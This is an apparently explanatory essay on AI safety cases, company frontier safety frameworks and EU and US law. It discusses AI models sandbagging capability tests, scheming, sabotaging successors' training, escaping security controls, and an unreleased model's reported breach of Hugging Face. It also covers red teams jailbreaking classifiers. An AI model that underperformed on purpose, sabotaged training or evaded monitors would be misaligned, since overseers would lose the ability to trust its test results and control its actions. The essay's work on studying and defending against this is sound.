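Goemans and colleagues begin with the threat and derive the tests from it. They define a risk model as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. The developer looks for the risk models that need the least skill, assuming that an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. The developer then turns each risk model into a set of tasks, such as hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find, and bases the pass marks on how well people at different skill levels do without the AI model. Finally, the developer tests the AI model on the tasks, alone or with people, depending on the kind of attacker.

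The testers must also show that a low score means low ability. They may have tried too little, with poor prompts or without the right tools. Or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model further on the tasks checks for both, though a hostile state might have better training examples than the developer.

Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for new kinds of attack the template relies on mitigations instead. The developer must watch for such attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this branch: the harm might come faster than the response, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

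The top claim is deliberately qualitative, because attaching test scores to a numerical risk threshold would suggest a rigour that nobody had achieved. Some side-claims are assumed without support, including that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

The inference from easy attacks to hard ones is also weaker than it looks, because a model might be useless to a beginner and still let an expert carry out ten times as many attacks. The template would miss this because it measures only whether an attacker moves up a level of skill. Goemans and colleagues list the volume of attacks as a subject for further work. Leading models have become far better at hacking since 2024, so a developer could hardly use the template for one of them today, but it is still a good example of how to get from a threat to a test.

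### Turning the effort to defeat safeguards into an estimate of risk

Inability arguments also became harder to make for biological and chemical weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic warned that its next model might need stricter safeguards, and in May it turned them on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) therefore starts with a hypothetical assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards.

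The top claim in the example is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, *T*, for one class of threats. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The assistant has refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily updates to fix them.

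The developer gets there in six steps:

1. Specialists in the threat write requests that represent the help a novice would need.
2. A red team tries to get those requests answered, and the developer records how long it takes to obtain each further answer.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get back in after a ban, and the developer adds that time.
4. Experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it.
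5. An "uplift model" combines these figures into the harm that the protected assistant adds.
6. The developer compares the result with *T* before release, repeats the tests while the assistant is in use, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the forecast is heading above *T*.

The expected harm per year in any scenario is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

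where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how attempts are spread over the time *t* that people invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after that much time. The uplift is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant. Safeguards enter through *p*(*t*). If a novice needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same chance of success comes only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time the red team needed to obtain *r* answers.

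With invented numbers, suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and anyone who completes the work has a 10% chance of success. Without an assistant, the work takes 200 days and 2% of them persist that long, which gives 20 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.04 successes a year. An unprotected assistant cuts the work to 60 days. If half persist that long, there is 1 success a year. Safeguards add 90 days, and if only 5% persist for the full 150 days, successes fall to 0.1 a year. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.06 successes a year, compared with 0.96 for the unprotected one.

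If the experts were wrong about persistence, and 15% would keep going for 150 days, the protected assistant would add 0.26 successes a year, more than four times as many as before, even though the safeguards and the red team's results haven't changed. The red team can measure how long it takes to beat the safeguards, but how long a would-be mass murderer would keep trying is a matter of judgement.

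Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions in the uplift model and say plainly that some are false, though a developer can choose inputs that err on the side of caution. They assume that:

- nobody succeeds in less than two weeks;
- the number of attempts each year is fixed;
- the attempts are independent of each other;
- the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes;
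- novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards;
- they make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The second and third look the most fragile. People who would otherwise never have tried might do so because a helpful assistant is available, and one person who finds a way past the safeguards can tell the rest. The paper partly addresses the spread of such workarounds by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In the example run, risk takes three months to rise above *T* because novices need time to do the work, so a one-month response is fast enough. The argument fails for a harm that takes days or only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that as an open question.

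The red team attacks refusal training and classifiers together, so the result includes any weakness they share. The argument also requires that the tested safeguards match the ones in use, that the red team be at least as able and motivated as real novices, and that the model behave in testing as it does in use. A forgotten route to the model without a classifier would break the first condition, however well the red team performed. Threats other than a novice using the assistant get much less attention. The claim that no other pathway matters rests on expert assessment, and the claim that nobody outside the company will remove the safeguards rests mostly on a one-sentence assertion that this seems unlikely.

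### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They argue that the record of other industries is no reason to trust AI safety cases that leave out the techniques that worked in those industries.

Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start with a finished model and consider only whether it is safe to release. In aerospace, the argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on careful decisions engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of that argument. Buhl and colleagues do recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release, but their advice has had little effect on the worked examples. In the misuse case, which is typical, none of the listed safeguards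 keeps dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so a developer who followed it would never have to consider whether the assistant needed that knowledge.

Feakins and colleagues also object that the AI literature has no consistent way to identify hazards. Safety engineers first define the system and its setting, then search for events that could cause harm, and only then argue that they have controlled them. AI researchers tend to start with a few catastrophic threats already chosen. This leaves it unclear, for example, whether a model that developers have given a slightly wrong goal is a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who should decide.

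This criticism is partly unfair to Goemans and colleagues, who make the choice of risk models an explicit claim and mention standard hazard analyses as possible support. But they leave the search for hazards to the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found the same gap in a case for a real model. If Google DeepMind had the hazard analysis, risk estimates or safety requirements that would normally support such a case, it had not published them. It also had not defined the "severe harm" that the case was supposed to exclude.

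The reviewers, six people working about one day a week for three months, also tested one of the case's main premises, that human staff under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They found two counter-examples. In 2012 a faulty release of trading software at Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Only the second clearly passes the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion. The incidents still put the premise in doubt, because in each one a single bad change got through ordinary checks and did enormous damage. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a deliberate saboteur could avoid notice.

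The third objection is that part of the argument is missing. Feakins and colleagues point out that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to its claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument connecting the two. The evidence is that the developer will monitor, revise the case and respond to emergencies. The missing argument would have to show that the developer will do this quickly enough to prevent the harm, and the template's own defeater is that it may not. Including the argument would have exposed this as the weakest step in that branch.

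Feakins and colleagues present their own case study in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events beneath that goal: a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they group the controls by stage (development, deployment and post-deployment) and attach evidence to each group.

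They work through the weapons example in more detail. The model's ability comes from its training data, which developers cannot clean completely, so they use human feedback to train the model to refuse. Because this is imperfect, they add training that makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for further measures. Under the British regulatory principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner can stop only when reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

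The case study records why each measure exists and at what stage it acts, which a list of safeguards does not. It does much less to show that the measures are sufficient. The diagram covers two hazards, takes its evidence from existing research and leaves some boxes for a developer to complete. The remaining risk that the owner accepts in the example is a side effect of the mitigation, since feedback training makes the model more inclined to flatter its users. The case study does not estimate how much weapons risk is left.

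### Arguing for a conclusion

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raises a different objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking, because their task would be to show that a model is safe. The harm would be greater at a company that would release the model anyway and wanted the document to make it look good. Greenblatt proposes that companies instead publish risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and broken commitments, and need not reach a verdict.

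Greenblatt also states the best reply. Evidence about AI risk will probably stay thin, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. In a safety case, thin evidence means the company has failed to show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, whereas in a risk report the same evidence could be read as "no compelling sign of danger". Greenblatt accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that a bad case would move anyone to act. The proposed compromise is to put a safety case inside the risk report, where others can criticise it.

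Whether the burden of proof matters seems to depend on who can reject the safety case. A regulator with licensing power can refuse a licence when the argument fails. Without such a regulator, the company that wrote the case also decides what happens if it is poor, and Greenblatt's worry is hard to answer.

In safety engineering, Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, and that their writers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues proposed a similar idea, a "risk case" that reviewers would read beside the safety case as if the AI were on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that the two would work badly together. Outside review is another remedy, and the counter-examples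 to DeepMind's premise suggest that it can work. In that instance, however, the reviewers did not know whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release the model.

A safety case can also become paperwork that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and trace the idea to Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, in part because the people who prepared the case assumed that a plane with decades of service was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues propose gathering evidence from the start of development, while engineers can still change the design. They think this also answers Greenblatt, since a proper safety case collects evidence of risk all along. Starting early would help keep evidence from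 arriving too late, but it would do less to counter a company's desire for a favourable answer.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but no longer does when developers are in a hurry and an AI can write a coherent case by itself. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who makes the decision sign a statement of what they do and do not understand, backed by tests of whether they can explain the argument, predict what would change it and challenge it. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, but they have not yet given the tests to any decision-maker.

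The fictional company also needed a safety case for the AI model itself, as a separate component. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't make such cases available to their customers, so real companies share this problem.

### Why a safety case needs a risk model

A safety case and a risk model can contain the same threats and test results, but they have different purposes. A risk model follows causes forward to harms and estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is. Someone writing a safety case looks for the smallest set of evidence that would justify a conclusion. Touzet and colleagues warn that even a perfect safety case would not by default explore every pathway to harm, and that substituting a claim about test tasks worsens the problem because such a claim no longer describes how an attack would unfold. An argument can therefore be persuasive even if its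 author never examined some of the scenarios that lead to harm.

They want the risk model to come first and supply evidence for the safety case. If a developer claims to have identified and estimated all the main hazards, a reviewer should ask to see the risk model. The uplift model in the misuse case provides such evidence for one pathway, but nothing comparable supports the claim that the other pathways don't matter.

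A risk model can also show how much confidence the top claim deserves. Suppose the top claim depends on ten sub-claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 99% sure of the top claim, the developer would have to be about 99.9% sure of every sub-claim. If the errors are linked, the chance that all ten are true could be as high as 95%, but the developer can't assume this without knowing how they are linked. Expert judgement supports at least six of the claims in the misuse case. If the same few experts supply it, one mistaken belief about attackers could undermine several of those claims, even though the usual diagrams would show them as separate boxes, each with its own evidence.

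## How company frameworks and the law match safeguards to threats

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and most published frameworks link a threat to its safeguards through a capability threshold. They differ in how fully they specify which attacker a safeguard should stop, which route the attacker would take, and how to test the safeguard. Laws in the European Union and the United States now require parts of the chain from threat to safeguard.

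### Anthropic's table

Anthropic lists its thresholds in a three-column table. The first column describes a dangerous capability or use, the second gives the plan Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and the third gives its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic uses these recommendations to guide its planning but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. The July 2026 version has four rows: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel kinds of these weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

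The row on known weapons, whose threshold is serious help to people with basic technical training, links safeguards to threats most fully. Its recommendation covers two routes, misuse of the product and theft of the weights. Against misuse, a developer should restrict what the model will do or quickly detect forbidden use, and should have a strong case that jailbreaks cannot "reliably, sustainably" defeat these measures. Against theft, the developer should take precautions such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. The wording allows for an occasional jailbreak, which makes sense if a weapons project needs many answers over several weeks, but not if one good answer would be enough.

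Anthropic's own plan for this row is to keep or improve its "ASL-3 protections" (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is its older scale of safeguards). These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. Because that minimum is based on earlier classifiers, it can become inadequate as models improve. A more capable model gives more help to anyone who gets past the classifier, so the same miss rate can mean more risk. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who adapt.

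The policy's change log contains some of the clearest reasoning from threat to safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. A critic could reply that one thief might publish the weights and give everyone access. But Anthropic's reasoning was specific enough to criticise because it named the attacker, the route and the reason for not guarding against it.

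### A threshold rewritten to fit the threat

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its policy's threshold for novel weapons. The April version covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new version covers models that can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model at every stage, from a weapon's design to its use, instead of recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

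The new wording is easier to test because it identifies the step at which most attackers now fail. Footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes, and set the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Testers could therefore ask whether such a team still needs the specialist, a narrower question than whether a model "significantly helps".

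It is harder to say whether the threshold became stricter. It now covers more weapons, because their consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19. But a model that speeds up a team's work without replacing the specialist might have counted as significant help before and would not now. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) explains only that the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

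The other two columns of this row stayed the same. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying pathways. The recommendation is more demanding. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and security should be roughly at level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND. GovAI explains that level 4 would protect the weights against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic's plan includes no such promise, so Anthropic identifies theft by a capable state as a pathway but does not commit to blocking it.

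The row on misaligned AI has a different weakness. The threat is that a widely trusted AI system could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how its successors are trained. The recommendation lists measures that act on this pathway, including code review, limits on the model's access and monitoring of its behaviour. Anthropic plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its risk reports, which would not in itself prevent sabotage. It says it expects to meet the recommendation as well.

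Anthropic has also had trouble defining the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which makes any safeguard that depends on it hard to apply too.

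Anthropic's framework leaves out some threats. GovAI notes that version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations without explanation. Cyber operations had been under assessment but had never been a formal category. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may consider these risks unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic ruled the threats out or moved them elsewhere.

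### OpenAI's claims and tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a test of whether a capability belongs in the framework. Among other conditions, OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

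Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development. For biological weapons, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the engineering without human help.

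OpenAI then sets out a procedure for choosing safeguards. Staff list the plausible ways in which the harm could happen in a given release, find safeguards against each, and choose a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a level it must reach. A Safeguards Report records the result, along with the residual risk. This covers nearly all six links. An appendix gives examples, organised by the claim that OpenAI would be trying to support. These are the ones for malicious users:

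| Claim | Possible safeguards | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Refusal training; removal of dangerous knowledge | Attacks by experts, scored by success for the resources spent; public rewards for jailbreaks |
| Monitoring stops misuse before the harm grows too large | Automatic blocking; human investigation; bans | Share of harmful requests caught; time taken to fix a known jailbreak; number of accounts a tester can open unnoticed |
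| The people with access will not misuse it | Identity checks; limits on who gets which abilities | Gradual release, with careful monitoring for abuse |

Evidence would be weakest for trusted access. The only test the table lists for it is to let more people in and watch for abuse, which could detect a rare but catastrophic misuse too late. OpenAI also calls the examples illustrative and says many of the techniques need further research.

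One change from the previous version of OpenAI's framework made the evidence fit the threat better. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question in a weapons test will get a low score, but the score is weak evidence of what an attacker with a jailbreak could do. OpenAI now tests each safeguard separately, though this brings back the problem of failures that several safeguards share.

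For a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five other claims, including that the model follows instructions, that overseers can catch harmful actions, and that it lacks the access it would need to do damage. In one proposed test, a "canary evaluation", testers check whether the model can get past a weaker copy of a security control. If it can't, they have some assurance about the stronger control in real use, as well as an early warning for later models.

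The security appendix is less precise. It lists good practices, such as restricting access and monitoring logs around the clock, but describes the attackers only as external and internal adversaries. OpenAI requires staff to write more detailed security threat models, but a reader of the framework cannot tell whether the controls are meant to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

In one row, the safeguard barely addresses the threat. For High self-improvement, OpenAI describes the risk that AI research may be starting to accelerate before the company has invested enough in safety and security, but the only safeguard it requires is security controls. These would keep a thief from using the model to speed up a rival programme, but would do little to stop safety research from falling behind inside OpenAI.

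OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards meet this standard, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor.

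### The empty entry for Critical models

In 2025, OpenAI wrote a temporary rule for Critical models instead of specifying safeguards. The rule required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI put Astra work under its strictest isolation rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. If monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Some Astra training and testing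 met the new rules and continued, while a significant number of jobs stayed paused. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to Astra and to another unreleased model's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release's protections against harmful cyber actions as significantly stronger.

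Whether OpenAI kept to its halt rule depends on whether the August controls count as the missing Critical standard. The controls are specific and fit the threat, since isolation limits what a model can reach and monitoring is meant to catch escape attempts. But OpenAI defined them when it already had a model that might need them. The company was therefore choosing the standard while it had a product waiting, and outsiders had no earlier standard for judging whether the controls were strong enough.

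The August changes also extend monitoring during training and testing. For a model with High hacking ability, the 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, but a model can do damage earlier, while it is being trained or tested. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

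OpenAI has since published parts of a broader approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says that OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. This shows the stage at which each safeguard applies, unlike a threshold linked mainly to release.

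### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Version 3, published in September 2025 and since revised as version 3.1, covers misuse, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. For misuse and research automation, it recommends a security level on RAND's scale. It recommends level 2 for models that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

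The security levels link theft of the model's weights to a standard that describes attackers of a given strength. For misuse through the product, Google DeepMind develops safeguards for the particular capability and writes a safety case, which a company governance body reviews before release. The framework therefore specifies more in advance about who might steal a model than about how much protection against misuse by customers is enough.

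Meta's original framework, from February 2025, starts with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then describes threat scenarios that could lead to them, such as an automated attack on a well-defended company network. A model's risk level depends on whether it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. OpenAI says this framework influenced its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

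Starting from scenarios helps ensure that every threshold is tied to a threat. However, the word "uniquely" creates a difficulty, because if three companies' models could each enable the same attack, none would do so uniquely, even though the attack would be easier than before any of them existed.

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI came closer to identifying individual barriers on a pathway. It listed critical steps in making a biological weapon and aimed its filters at requests for help with those steps. It also published a target that the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions.

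A public number is useful because anyone with a suitable set of questions can check it. But xAI did not derive this one from an estimate of harm. At a 5% answer rate, someone who needs three answers would get them, on average, by asking 60 differently worded questions. The figure would be more useful if xAI also stated how many attempts it expects an attacker to make before monitoring catches them, and how much a few answers would help the attacker.

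### Fixed lists or strong arguments

Companies and some of their critics disagree about whether a framework should name safeguards in advance. Early versions of Anthropic's policy attached specific lists of controls to each AI Safety Level (ASL). In October 2024 Anthropic replaced many of the details with general standards that safeguards had to meet. Its update page shows that it published its planned ASL-3 controls separately and called the descriptions non-binding. The planned controls included four layers of protection against misuse and 17 security measures, such as fake model weights to lure intruders. Version 3.0 of the policy went further and replaced fixed requirements for future models with recommendations that developers make "strong arguments" for safety.

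Anthropic considers lists of safeguards for models that don't exist yet "overly rigid", so it prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. Its first year under the policy gives this view some support. According to Anthropic, one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. The delay broke the rule but probably made the results better. Anthropic also found that a three-month schedule had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

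The same review also contains evidence in favor of written requirements. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin in the policy. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, but they are more serious than a three-day delay because they affect whether a low score means low ability. The written requirements gave Anthropic a standard to measure itself against and helped readers understand what had gone wrong.

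*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong forum discussion, contains an early version of the dispute. A critic of the 2024 policy contrasted evaluations defined in advance with ones that "employees design and run on the fly", and objected that a chief executive with strong incentives to release a model would make the final decision. Another participant answered that the old policy had not fully specified its evaluations either, and that under the new one the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) would only approve or reject a report arguing that the model stayed below a threshold. If this is right, Anthropic gave up less precision than the critic thought, but the conflict of interest remains because the people approving the report still work for the company that wants to release the model.

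According to GovAI, fixed requirements can give a company a reason to decide that its model has not crossed a threshold, if crossing it would force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. A similar situation arose in February 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed it had become difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the commitment to an affirmative case. These events don't show that cost influenced the decision, but an outsider could not have ruled it out.

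GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. They became more positive after studying the text, partly because the old promise had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. They also doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that nobody would keep. They note that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place.

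Anthropic's policy still contains some firm conditions. If the company has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to do so. It also promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports or report the change, so the list of safeguards can change while leaving a record of what the company removed.

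The main problem with relying on strong arguments is deciding who judges their strength. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. But its policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report involves a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review. GovAI points out that in most other cases Anthropic will be judging its own work.

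The two sides can be partly reconciled, because a company can commit to a test in advance without committing to particular safeguards. It could promise, for instance, that a skilled team with a stated budget will fail to get a stated amount of weapons help from its model within a month, and let its engineers achieve this with any mixture of training, filters and monitoring. New techniques would not make such a promise obsolete, and an outside tester could check it. OpenAI's procedure comes close because it sets a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but OpenAI doesn't publish those levels in its framework. xAI published a level but didn't connect it to what an attacker would need.

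### What European law requires

According to GovAI, company frameworks helped to shape legislation including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The European rules go furthest in requiring the steps that connect a threat to its safeguards.

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever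 is higher.

The safety and security chapter follows an order close to the six links:

1. The company identifies systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
2. It writes risk scenarios for each one, and uses them to model how the harm could come about.
3. It estimates the risk and compares it with tiers that it has defined beforehand, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty.
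4. It adopts safety mitigations that are robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks.
5. It sets a security goal that names the threat actors its security must stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders.
6. It reports to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold.

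The last requirement resembles a safety case with its defeaters. The scenario requirement makes companies describe the pathways that the Seoul commitments omitted, and the security goal would reveal whether a company has listed controls without specifying whom they should stop. Under this rule, a company would have to state and defend choices like Anthropic's 2025 decision about insiders.

The Code also requires a company's framework to describe, at a high level, the mitigations it would need when a model reaches each risk tier, including future tiers. The company can choose these measures and change them later, so the Code doesn't impose a fixed list.

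Much still depends on judgement, because the company defines its own tiers and chooses its own scenarios, and the Code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The full reports go to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. A regulator may therefore be able to trace a safeguard to the threat it is meant to stop even when an outside researcher cannot.

### What California and New York require

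California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations based on their assessments, use outsiders to assess how well the mitigations work, protect unreleased weights, and manage risks from models they use internally.

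California's law defines the threats it covers through its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law's thresholds for harm are far lower than the "thousands" of victims and "hundreds of billions" of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a safeguard that is good enough for OpenAI's definition may leave risks that California counts as catastrophic.

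SB 53 works mainly by making developers follow what they have published. It doesn't require them to publish scenarios, assign each mitigation to a step or state a tolerable level of risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives outsiders some of the record of changes they have lacked. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a promise to "apply appropriate mitigations" is much harder to break than a promise that a filter will withstand a particular test.

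New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws rely on published frameworks, so the RAISE Act adds little to the link between threats and safeguards. But it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger. The shorter deadline could help a regulator learn sooner that a safeguard has missed a pathway to harm.

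### Documents written for compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for legal duties. OpenAI (2026) announced its document in May, explaining that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and that the new document shows how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework serves the same purpose. Anthropic says it wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the risks it considers most important and to deal with any further legal requirements elsewhere.

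The law has led companies to address, in their separate compliance frameworks, some threats that they had left out of their main ones. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the criteria for severe harm, and assigned it to usage policies and misuse investigations. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a heading for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU Code requires companies to address. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence and radiological and nuclear weapons, which have no row in the table of its main policy.

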